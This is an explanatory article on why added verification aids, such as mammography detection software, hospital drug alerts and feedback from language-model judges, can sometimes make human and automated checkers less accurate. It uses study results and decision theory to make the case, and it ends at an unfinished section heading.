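# Why Added Verification Aids Can Make Human and Automated Judges Worse

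## What a verification aid is, and when it can do harm

A verification aid is anything added to a checking task to help the checker, such as software that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray or a model answer for an exam marker. People have used such aids for decades. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do a good deal of checking too, much of it on text that other language models wrote, and their developers give them similar aids. These aids usually help, but sometimes a checker, whether a person or a language model, does worse with an aid than without it.

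Breast cancer screening provides an early, well-measured case. Researchers in Britain were testing R2 ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection (CAD) program that marks regions of a mammogram that may contain cancer. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave twenty practising film readers sixty sets of mammograms, thirty of which contained cancer, along with the program's marks. The readers sent only 52% of the cancers for further tests, compared with 76% in an earlier trial of the same program. The researchers therefore showed the new films without the marks to nineteen other readers, who caught 68% of the cancers.

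The gap was widest for cancers on films where the program had marked nothing. Readers using the program caught 21% of these cancers, while readers without it caught 46%. Where the program had marked the wrong place, the figures were 53% and 66%.

Some of this is less alarming than it looks, because the researchers chose cases to study what readers do after the program fails. The program missed twenty of the thirty cancers in their set, about twice its failure rate in the earlier trial. The researchers also could not assign readers at random, because the second group was not part of the original plan. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on film. Without them the comparison is 61% against 73%, which chance still does not easily explain. So the study is good evidence that an aid can make readers worse on an unfavourable mix of cases, but it does not show much about how the program affected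 patients in ordinary clinics. Nobody had told the readers that the program was doing badly, and five of the ten who answered the questionnaire thought its marks were more useful than before, because fewer of them were distracting.

### Judges and their aids

A *judge* here is a person or program that decides whether a piece of work, a case or a system is acceptable or contains a fault. The film readers were judges in this sense. A *language-model judge* is a language model asked to grade, compare or find faults in outputs. An *agent* is a language model that works in several steps and can call tools. Agents can also be judges, but much of the evidence on how models respond to bad help comes from agents doing other work.

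Aids differ in what they leave for the judge to do. A warning, like a mark on a mammogram, shows the judge where to look but leaves the decision open. A verdict is a complete answer ("this review is fake") that the judge can accept or reject. Evidence is material the judge can check the work against. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a case in which evidence changed a judge's decision. A user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an automated assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not settle the question. A language-model judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. Once the judge also had the passages, one of which gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, it flagged the reply.

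Standards, such as a reference answer or a rubric (a list of points to grade against), describe what good work looks like. Finally, inspection tools do nothing until the judge uses them. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three such tools: a web search, a program that runs code, and a second language model that reads documents and reports back.

An aid designed for one of these categories can be used as if it belonged to another. R2 ImageChecker's designers meant it only to issue warnings, but Alberdi and colleagues suspected that readers who had noticed something odd on a film took the absence of a mark as a verdict that the oddity was harmless. The same document can also be an aid in one setup and part of the task in another. Kumar and colleagues point out that general-purpose language-model judges see the user's request and the answer, sometimes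 with a rubric or reference, while judges built to check summaries also see the source document. Every claim of harm therefore needs an *unaided baseline*, which is the same judge working on the same cases without the aid.

### The measures

Two numbers describe a judge who gives yes-or-no verdicts. *Sensitivity*, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of real faults the judge finds. The *false-positive rate* is the share of sound items the judge flags. (Medical papers usually report specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate.) Neither sensitivity nor the false-positive rate is much use alone, because a judge who flags everything has perfect sensitivity, and a judge who has only become more reluctant to flag will raise fewer false alarms but miss more faults.

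Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading when faults are rare. If one item in a hundred is faulty, a judge who passes everything is 99% accurate. *Balanced accuracy* averages the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items passed, so a judge who passes everything, or flips a coin, scores 0.5. The film readers with the program averaged 52% sensitivity and 90% specificity, for a balanced accuracy of 0.71. Those without it had 68% and 86%, or 0.77. The aided readers raised slightly fewer false alarms, a difference that could be chance, but not nearly enough to offset the extra cancers they missed if the two kinds of error count equally. Most people would say that a missed cancer counts for more in screening.

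Other measures describe what a judge does with the aid. The *adoption rate* is how often a judge or agent uses an aid's output in its final answer. Experimenters usually plant a wrong output and count how often it appears there. Yang and colleagues explain that a high adoption rate does not prove over-reliance, because people give a model a search tool so that it can learn things it does not know, and a model that knows nothing about a question has little basis for rejecting what it finds. They therefore add the *override rate*, which counts adoption of the wrong output only on items that the model answers correctly without the tool, where adopting it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. In their tests, an item qualified if the model got it right without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

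*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output instead of doing one's own checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the standard definition from aviation research, which covers errors of omission, where people overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, where they follow a machine's wrong advice. *Alert fatigue* is the tendency to respond less to warnings after many have been false or unimportant. *Calibration* is how well a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. A calibrated judge who reports being 80% sure on each of a hundred cases is right on about eighty of them.

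In *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) warn against attributing all the trouble to over-reliance. The word can obscure several different causes, and training that counters one of them may do nothing about the others.

### Worse than what?

Someone who reports that an aid "made people worse" may mean that people using it did worse than they would have done alone, worse than the aid would have done alone, or worse only on the cases where the aid was wrong. The evidence for these three claims is very different.

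*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a fairly large gain, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two was better alone. The same team later repeated the analysis for generative AI, with AI agents doing nearly all of the searching, reading and data extraction. The October 2026 release of that work, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), reports a gain of 0.53 over people alone, from 1,955 results in 420 papers, and a shortfall of 0.35 against the better of the two alone, from the 171 results that allowed the comparison.

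Aids do not generally make people worse than they are unaided, so anyone who claims they do has to say under which conditions. On average, though, aided people do worse than the better of the person or the aid working alone. These pooled figures cover many kinds of work besides checking, including writing, and results vary so much between experiments that the average predicts little about any particular task. In the 2024 data, the shortfall was clear for tasks where people chose between fixed options (−0.27), and checking is mostly that kind of task.

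An aid can make people more accurate and still leave them less accurate than the aid alone. In one study recounted by Vaccaro and colleagues, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, an AI system 73%, and people with the system's predictions 69%. The aid improved their accuracy by 14 points, but relying on the system alone would have been better. When the task was classifying photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Which comparison matters depends on the available options. Where law or caution rules out letting software decide alone, the system's solo accuracy has little practical relevance.

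The third claim, that judges do worse where the aid errs, is the easiest to demonstrate and the easiest to overinterpret. A recent review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly, but only 19.8% when a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category. A judge who ever follows an aid will do worse on the cases where it is wrong, more or less by definition, because following it in those cases can only turn right answers into wrong ones. Whether the aid did harm overall depends on how those losses compare with the gains on the cases where it was right.

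### The arithmetic of a second opinion

That weighing can be made exact. Take a judge who gives yes-or-no verdicts, and an aid that gives one too. Where the two agree, suppose the judge sticks to the verdict; accuracy does not change. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and everything depends on how often the judge switches. Let *a* be the adoption rate on cases where the judge alone would have been wrong and the aid is right, and *b* the adoption rate on cases where the judge alone would have been right and the aid is wrong. Then:

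**change in accuracy = a × P(judge wrong, aid right) − b × P(judge right, aid wrong)**

The first term counts errors that the aid corrects, the second counts right answers that it makes wrong, and *b* is the override rate from above. The formula also works for questions with more than two possible answers, as long as the judge ends up with either the original answer or the aid's. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) gives the formula's basic form, in which the change in the chance of a correct decision equals the chance that the computer helps minus the chance that it hinders. Splitting each chance into how often the opportunity arises and how often the judge takes it separates the aid's quality from the judge's behaviour.

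Now suppose the judge cannot tell good advice from bad and follows it equally often in both situations, so that *a* = *b*. The chance that the judge is wrong and the aid right is the aid's accuracy minus the share of cases that both get right. The chance that the judge is right and the aid wrong is the judge's accuracy minus that same share. Subtract one from the other and the shared part cancels:

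**change in accuracy = a × (aid accuracy − judge accuracy)**

An aid therefore makes an undiscerning judge more accurate if the aid is more accurate than the judge, and less accurate if the aid is less accurate. The effect is larger the more often the judge follows the aid.

Suppose the judge is right on 85% of cases and the aid on 80%, and their errors are independent.

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
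|---|---|---|
| **Judge right** | 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 | 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17 |
| **Judge wrong** | 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12 | 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 |

The aid is right where the judge is wrong on 12% of cases, and wrong where the judge is right on 17%. If the judge follows the aid in a fraction *a* of the first group and *b* of the second, the aid helps only when 0.12 × *a* exceeds 0.17 × *b*, which requires *b*/*a* to be below about 0.71. A judge who follows the aid in 60% of all disagreements drops from 85% accuracy to 82%. A judge who follows it in 60% of the disagreements where it is right and 30% of those where it is wrong rises to about 87%. Yang and colleagues measured an average override rate of 56.4% when they planted plausible wrong answers in web search results. With that value of *b*, the judge in this example would have to accept at least 80% of the good corrections to avoid losing accuracy.

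Assuming that errors are unrelated favours the aid. When judge and aid tend to fail on the same cases, corrections and traps become rarer by the same amount. Because corrections were already less common, the judge must then be more selective about following the aid. If judge and aid are both wrong on 10% of cases instead of 3%, the aid offers a correction on 5% and a trap on 10%, so *b*/*a* must stay below one half for the aid to help. Such overlap seems to be common. In the mammography trial that Povyakalo and colleagues re-analysed, the program correctly marked 37 of the 45 cancers that most readers caught, but only 4 of the 15 that at least half of them missed.

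The formula also helps interpret the hotel review and bird results. On the hotel reviews, people who followed the machine in about 78% of disagreements, chosen at random, would have gained the same 14 points, so the total doesn't show whether they could tell good advice from bad. On the birds, the machine was 8 points less accurate than the people, so following it indiscriminately would have lowered their accuracy, but they gained 9 points. If the errors were unrelated, they must have accepted at least 65% of the machine's good corrections and at most 22% of its bad ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the machine at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. These results are consistent with that, though they cover only two tasks.

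The formula leaves out any change in how the judge examines a case. It assumes that the aid only adds an opinion to the verdict the judge would have reached alone. But many aids flag nothing in most cases, and the absence of a flag can change how a judge examines them. The formula can cover a reader who sees a shadow but dismisses it because the program did not mark it. In that case "no mark" counts as a verdict of "no cancer", and the extra cancers missed on unmarked films belong under *b*. It cannot cover a reader who stops searching early because the film has no marks, since she never forms an opinion for the aid to override. Alberdi and colleagues thought that both were probably happening, but their data could not separate them. Another hint that aids change how readers search is that aided readers caught 81% of the cancers the program had marked correctly, while unaided readers caught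 90% of the same cancers. That difference may well be chance. If it is real, the formula cannot account for it, because it assumes that a correct verdict from the aid never lowers accuracy.

Effects like these are easy to miss in overall figures. In another mammography study, reported by Patient Care Online, radiologists caught 63.2% of the cancers that appeared within a year when they worked without computer help and 62% with it. For cancers that the software had not marked, though, the figure fell from 37.4% to 30.1%. The trial that Povyakalo and colleagues re-analyzed had also found no average effect, with fifty readers who each read 180 cases both with and without the program. The re-analysis found that the 44 less discerning readers gained 1.6 percentage points on the easier cancers, while the six most discerning lost 14.5 points on the hard ones. The 14.5-point loss calls for some caution,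 because the analysts chose the groups after looking at the data, and people picked for an unusually good first score tend to do worse the second time even without an aid. The analysts considered this and thought it unlikely to explain much.

### Why free information ought not to hurt

It is a little surprising that an aid can make a judge worse, since the judge can always ignore it. For an ideal judge, a theorem rules this out. The best-known version is in a three-page note by the statistician I. J. Good, *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back through Leonard Savage in 1954 and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, also had a proof, in a note published only decades later as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

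In the proof, a judge must choose an act *j*, such as pass or reject. The item is in some state *i*, such as sound or faulty, and the judge gives each state a probability P(i). Each act has a payoff u(j, i) that depends on the state. Without the aid, the judge does best by picking the act with the highest expected payoff.

Now let the aid produce one of several results *k*, where P(k | i) is the chance of result *k* when the item is in state *i*. Define

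f(j, k) = the sum over i of P(i) × P(k | i) × u(j, i)

This is the part of act *j*'s expected payoff that comes from the situations where the aid produces result *k*. Add it up over all results and the chances P(k | i) sum to one, which leaves the ordinary expected payoff of act *j*. So the judge without the aid gets

max over j of [ the sum over k of f(j, k) ]

The judge with the aid sees *k* first, revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating on evidence), and only then picks the best act for that result. Averaged over the results, this yields

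the sum over k of [ max over j of f(j, k) ]

The second quantity is at least as large as the first. The act that is best without the aid is still an option after each result *k*, so the best act for that result is at least as good. Summing over all results gives the inequality. The two quantities are equal only if a single act is best for every result. The aid then adds nothing, but it does no harm.

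The statistician David Blackwell had reached a more general result in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). In his comparison, one source of information is at least as informative as another if someone with the first could imitate the second by adding random noise. Blackwell's theorem, as stated in QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, is that this holds exactly when every ideal decision maker can do at least as well with the first source as with the second, whatever the decision. A judge with a case file and an aid can imitate a judge with only the file by ignoring the aid, so an ideal judge can do at least as well with both as with the file alone.

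If the ideal judge has the 80% aid from the earlier example and knows only that its own verdicts are right 85% of the time, it never switches. When the two disagree, the odds are 17 to 12 that the judge is right, so its accuracy stays at 85%. The aid improves accuracy only when the judge can tell its strong cases from its weak ones. Suppose the judge is right 95% of the time on half the cases and 75% on the other half, knows which half is which, and the aid is right 80% of the time on both. The ideal judge keeps its own verdicts on the first half, takes the aid's on the second, and reaches 87.5%. A judge with the same skill but without the calibration to tell which cases are weak gains nothing from the aid, or loses accuracy by using it.

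The theorem concerns the judge's expected payoff before it sees the evidence, so an aid can still make the result worse in a particular case if the evidence happens to mislead. A higher expected payoff also doesn't require higher sensitivity. An ideal judge may reasonably let a few more minor faults through if the aid helps it avoid many harmful false alarms.

### Where real judges depart from the ideal

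Good's proof assumes that using the aid takes no time or attention, but in practice it takes both away from the case. R2 ImageChecker put about two marks on each case on average, and most screening cases contain no cancer, so readers who checked the marks were mostly looking at healthy tissue. Even a small resulting loss of accuracy can cancel the aid's benefit. In the example just given, if dealing with the aid lowers the judge's accuracy on its strong half from 95% to 90%, overall accuracy falls back to 85%, the same as without the aid.

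Information can also do harm more subtly, by changing the activity it was meant to guide. In an example from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography should decline a free summary of the novel's plot, because knowing the villain spoils the book. Similarly, a judge who has read another's verdict can no longer form a fresh first impression.

The proof also assumes that the judge is right about how reliable the aid is. If the judge overrates it, the information can be worse than none. A small example in Whitmeyer's *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) adapts easily to checking. Approving a sound item earns 20, approving a faulty one loses 30, and rejecting earns nothing, so approval is worthwhile only if the item is more than 60% likely to be sound. Half of all items are sound. The aid gives either a low reading, which means the item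 is certainly faulty, or a high one, which raises the chance that it is sound to 9/16, or about 56%, still too low to approve. A judge who understands the aid therefore rejects everything and earns zero, the same as without the aid. But if the judge overrates the aid and believes after a high reading that the item is 62.5% likely to be sound, it approves and loses 1.875 on average each time. High readings occur in eight cases out of nine, so using the aid loses this judge about 1.67 per item on average.

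Trusting an aid too little is much less harmful than trusting it too much. A judge who moves only part of the way from its starting belief to the one the evidence warrants can miss opportunities, but on average never ends up worse off than with no information. Whitmeyer credits this result to earlier work by Morris and Shin and by Braghieri. For any judge who overreacts, however, there are decisions in which the expected loss is arbitrarily large. That is a fairly strong reason to err on the side of trusting an aid too little when its quality is in doubt.

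The film readers fit this description fairly well. All twenty had used the program in the earlier trial, where no more than one in four unmarked films in any test set showed a cancer, so the absence of marks was reassuring. In the new set, one in three did. Readers who relaxed when a film was unmarked were applying a rule that had worked in the earlier trial but no longer held. Alberdi and colleagues remark that using the absence of marks this way could be called rational.

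An aid can also do harm by changing how the judge uses other evidence. An ideal judge combines the aid's output with all the evidence it would have had anyway, but a real one may let the aid replace some of that evidence, as when a reader searches a film less thoroughly because software has already checked it. The comparison is then between all the evidence without the aid and part of the evidence with it. Blackwell's theorem does not rank those two, because the reader cannot reconstruct the part of the film they did not look at. Language models can fail in a related way even with all the material in front of them. When Kumar and colleagues gave a language-model judge a correct reference summary alongside the source article, the judge lost most of the precision it had gained from the article, although an ideal judge could have ignored the summary.

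The last assumption is that the source is not trying to persuade. Strictly, this is a special case of being right about reliability, because an ideal judge who knows how a biased source selects its evidence can discount it and be no worse off. The harm comes from treating selected evidence as a fair sample. Suppose that half of all software is sound, and that sound software passes any given test 90% of the time and faulty software 50%. A vendor shows a judge three passes. If the vendor ran only those three tests, the software is about 85% likely to be sound. If the vendor ran six and would have shown three passes whenever it got at least three, the probability is about 60%, because faulty software passes at least three of six tests about two times in three. The judge sees the same results in both cases. Whitmeyer cites a further result that a hostile source can always find some way to exploit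 a judge who overreacts to evidence, but can never exploit one who underreacts.

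## What too many false alarms do to people and to models

When faults are rare, an aid can judge 90% of all items correctly and still be wrong in eleven of every twelve alarms it raises. People who work with such alarms tend to stop responding to them. Language models have so far mostly acted on the false alarms they receive, which causes a different kind of damage.

### Thresholds and base rates

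Most alarms go off when a score, such as how far a patient's heart rate is from normal, passes a threshold. Faulty and fault-free items have overlapping scores, so no threshold separates them completely. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but also flags more fault-free items. Designers of safety equipment usually set it very low because they worry most about missed emergencies. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach.

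How many alarms are real also depends on the *base rate*, the share of items that are faulty to begin with. Suppose that 1% of items are faulty, and that the aid has 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate. Out of 10,000 items:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Sound** | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms are real, or 1 in 12, a share statisticians call the *positive predictive value*. The absence of an alarm is much more reliable, since only 1 in 892 unflagged items is faulty. The alarm is still informative, because a flagged item is about eight times as likely to be faulty as an average one, but anyone who checks a flagged item will usually find nothing wrong.

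Answering every alarm is still worthwhile if missing a real fault is more than eleven times as bad as making a needless check, because each real fault found comes with eleven needless checks. Missing a cardiac arrest easily meets that threshold, but missing a spelling mistake probably doesn't.

Raising the threshold would make the alarms more believable, but the aid would miss more faults. If the scores of sound and faulty items follow bell curves of equal width, cutting this aid's false-positive rate to 1% would lower its sensitivity to about 59%. Three in eight alarms would then be real, and the aid would miss four in ten faults. Only an aid that better separates sound items from faulty ones can improve both the false-positive rate and sensitivity at once.

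Language-model judges face the same trade-off. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of agents that write software, ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half of them correct. Seven lenient models accepted 77–95% of the wrong code, while three strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct code. Strictness made little difference to how well the models told correct code from wrong code. No model's sensitivity exceeded its false-positive rate by more than 15 points, so balanced accuracy was at most 0.575.

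False alarms also add up when several checks examine the same item. If ten checks each wrongly flag 5% of sound items, and they err independently, about 40% of sound items get at least one flag (1 − 0.95^10). If 1% of items are faulty, that means about 40 flagged sound items for each faulty one, even if the checks together catch every fault. To keep the combined false-positive rate at 5%, each check would need a rate of about 0.5%. Real checks often wrongly flag the same items, which lowers the total, but a team that keeps adding reasonable-looking checks can still end up flagging a large part of its good work.

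### The cry wolf effect

After many false alarms, people respond more slowly and less often, and some stop responding altogether. Researchers still call this "cry wolf", after the fable of the shepherd boy and the 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, about false alarms, by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz.

People can adjust to false alarms only if they find out that the alarms were false. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments on advice from chatbots rather than alarms, in which participants who received the correct answers as feedback adjusted their reliance to the chatbot's actual reliability. Their trust started high, so experience mostly lowered it. People who answer an alarm usually get this kind of feedback because they see whether anything was wrong, but a fault that the alarm missed may go undiscovered for months.

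*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90% of participants answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were real, a habit known as probability matching. The other 10% answered all of them or none. Matching is usually a poor policy. If 70% of alarms are real and a person cannot tell which, answering a random 70% of them is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while answering all of them is right 70% of the time. In the example with one real alarm in twelve, a matcher would answer only a twelfth of the alarms and so act on 7 or 8 of the 90 faults the aid caught.

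Matching is not universal, though. Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments in 2014 with a simulated chemical plant. When participants had no way to check an alarm, most either followed nearly all alarms or ignored nearly all. Ignoring them became common only when half or fewer were real. When participants could check, they mostly abandoned these extremes, except with the least reliable alarms.

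An alarm system also affects people while it is silent. Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguished *compliance*, acting when the alarm sounds, from *reliance*, carrying on as normal when it does not. On this account, false alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and missed faults should mainly reduce reliance. People who stop complying but keep looking for faults do about as well as they would without the aid, but those who ignore the alarms and have also stopped looking, because they expect the machine to detect faults, may do much worse.

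Experiments only partly support a clean separation between compliance and reliance. In a 2010 study by Gérard and Manzey, people cut their unchecked compliance by about a quarter when the share of real alarms fell from 90% to 70%. Their reliance fell by as much when the share of correct silences dropped only from 98% to 93%. But a 2007 experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley suggested that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance, perhaps because people who see repeated false alarms lose faith in the whole device.

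### Is there a minimum reliability?

In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated how reliable an aid has to be before it is better than no aid. They gathered 35 comparisons from 16 studies in which people did a task with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each comparison +1 if the aid significantly helped, −1 if it significantly hurt, and 0 otherwise, though a few scored +2 or −2. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero where the aid was right 70% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

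Many later papers cite the 70% figure, but it is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) redid the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether software that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more of its controllers. The new analysis used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and measured the size of each effect instead of whether it reached significance. Its line crossed zero at 65%, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%.

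The evidence for a crossing point is weak. Only two of the twelve studies found that an aid made people worse, and both came from one research group using very similar tasks. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have located a crossing point. The individual results also vary widely. An aid that was right 67% of the time helped a great deal in one artificial search task, while an aid that was right 80% of the time gave no benefit in a simulation of drone operation.

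There is also little theoretical reason to expect a universal minimum. By the formula in the previous section, an aid helps an undiscerning judge when it is more accurate than that judge, so the crossing point should move with the judge's skill. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, similarly describe earlier findings as showing that automation improves the combined result when it is highly reliable, meaning more reliable than the person alone. They add that people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability falls below a threshold, which they put at about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it. The cry wolf effect therefore does not always protect people from a bad aid.

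Overall reliability is also the wrong measure of an aid when faults are rare. The aid in the table above is right 90% of the time, well above 70%, but eleven in twelve of its alarms are false. Rein and colleagues included an aid that was right 95% of the time but caught only 40% of the signals, and it still helped. They tried sensitivity, false-positive rate and positive predictive value as alternatives, but none reliably predicted how much an aid helped.

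The kind of error may matter more. In a 2007 experiment by Dixon and colleagues, one aid caught every fault but raised false alarms on 80% of normal events. Another raised no false alarms but caught only 20% of faults. Both were right 60% of the time. The first aid made people much worse on both measures of performance, by more than two standard deviations. The second aid's effects were mixed and could have been due to chance. A 2006 experiment by Dixon and Wickens found no clear difference between the two kinds of error, so this isn't settled. Recent work on driving is also mixed. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants ignored the warning sounds whether or not they were fairly reliable. The same paper cites simulator studies in which drivers complied with warnings about equally often despite different false alarm rates.

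### Alerts in hospitals

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence comes from software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions, such as two drugs that interact badly. Medical researchers call dismissing such an alert "overriding" it. That is nearly the opposite of the override rate defined earlier, so "dismiss" is clearer here.

Doctors dismiss most medication alerts. In 2006, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of these alerts and found dismissal rates of 49% to 96%. Two later studies found rates near the top of that range. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) reports that doctors at one large hospital dismissed 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) covers 4.4 million alerts in two Saudi hospitals, where staff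 dismissed 95%. The software in those hospitals produced more than three alerts for every medication ordered for inpatients.

The usual explanation is alert fatigue, a term that covers at least two ideas. Clinicians may be overloaded, with too much to read and too little time to pick out what matters, or they may become desensitised to an alert because they have seen it so often. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate the two using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The records held about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

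For each additional reminder per visit, the clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for each increase of five percentage points in the share that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats of this kind. The clinicians' workload, counted in patients or visits per year, made no difference to how often they accepted alerts.

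Ancker and colleagues looked for desensitisation by following six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance did not start high and then fall, as it should have if novelty were wearing off. They do cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so desensitisation may occur with some alerts. Their own data are observational, and one result fits the overload explanation badly: clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted more of the reminders. Repeated alerts are also hard to interpret, because a doctor who dismisses the same warning for the third time may have stopped reading it or may have considered it properly the first time.

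*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors and found mainly negative effects in 30, positive ones in 14 and mixed ones in 4. In some of these studies, staff had deliberately switched alarms off. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than 10, though this finding rests partly on the nurses' own reports. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), one clinician described opening a patient's chart with a specific goal and dismissing whatever alert appeared first, which suggests that timing matters. Another said that staff at their hospital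 had no alert fatigue because the alerts were so poor that nobody relied on them.

### Are the dismissals mistakes?

If eleven in twelve alerts are false, a doctor who judged every alert correctly would still dismiss about 90% of them. In the better studies, experts therefore review a sample of the dismissals. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug interaction alerts from primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts. The researchers then reviewed eight dismissals from each of the 62 clinicians who dismissed most often, and judged 338 of the 496, or 68%, to be appropriate. The rest exposed patients to dangers such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

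Most dismissals in the sample were correct, but someone who dismissed every alarm in the earlier example would also be right 92% of the time, and would catch nothing. The share of real warnings that people dismiss is a more useful measure, and the Harvard figures allow a rough estimate of it. Clinicians dismissed 60% of alerts, and 32% of those dismissals were wrong, so if the sample was typical, they wrongly dismissed about 19% of all alerts. Even if every alert they accepted was real, they would have dismissed 19 of every 59 real warnings, or nearly a third. The true share could be higher, since some of the accepted alerts were probably unnecessary, or lower, since the sample came from the clinicians who dismissed the most alerts.

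The type of alert also matters. In the Saudi hospitals, reviewers most often found fault with dismissals of drug allergy alerts. Dismissing one can lead to anything from hives to anaphylactic shock.

These dismissal studies didn't measure how doctors prescribe without alerts, so they don't show that doctors prescribe worse with them. Ancker and colleagues do cite some evidence that the interruptions cause harm. In laboratory research, frequent false alarms lowered performance on the tasks they interrupted.

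### A model that acted on false alarms

Language models can receive false alarms too. In a repair loop, a model writes a response, a judge reports what is wrong with it, and the model revises it. Kumar and colleagues tested what happens when the judge lacks the information it needs. They used IFEval, a set of requests whose requirements a program can check, such as a limit on length. The 1,080 responses had 1,664 requirements in total, and the writing model had met 84% of them. The judge saw only the responses, not the requests, so it could not know the requirements. In a second group of revisions, the model received only an instruction to revise, with no report from a judge.

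| Feedback to the writing model | Requirements fixed | Requirements broken | Met afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from the uninformed judge | 90 | 331 | 70% |
| Instruction to revise, nothing more | 98 | 56 | 87% |

With the reports, the writing model fixed about as many faults as it did without them, but it broke almost six times as many requirements that it had already met. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331 broken requirements. The other 146 broke as a side effect of edits aimed at something else, so a false alarm can do damage well beyond the requirement it flags. The model still had the original request and could have checked each flagged problem against it.

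Repeating the process made the responses worse. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then to 71% and 68% over three rounds, while the model that was simply told to revise ended at 90%. The later losses were smaller, but that is weak evidence that the model grew more cautious, since it was never told that the earlier complaints were wrong. The harm also appeared under more realistic conditions. When the judge received the user's request without the requirements, as if the operator had given them separately, one round still lowered the share by 8 points. When a different model served as the uninformed judge and received only the responses, the drop was about 9 points.

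The comparison with no report came out differently in arithmetic, where the uninformed judge's reports lowered the share of correct solutions from 88% to 85%, a drop that could be chance, while the bare instruction to revise lowered it to 69%. Being told to revise seems to work like an alarm that goes off for every item. On IFEval the model could reread the request and find real omissions, but a finished calculation gave it less to check against, and it changed answers that had been right. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) similarly reports that models that had to explain and fix code tended to assume that correct code contained a defect.

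*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) also found that persistent bad feedback left tool-using agents worse off than no feedback. The contrast with people isn't quite fair, because doctors dismiss alerts after seeing thousands of them, whereas Kumar's model had no record of how often this judge was wrong. A new doctor might well act on the first few alerts too.

### Do models get used to false alarms?

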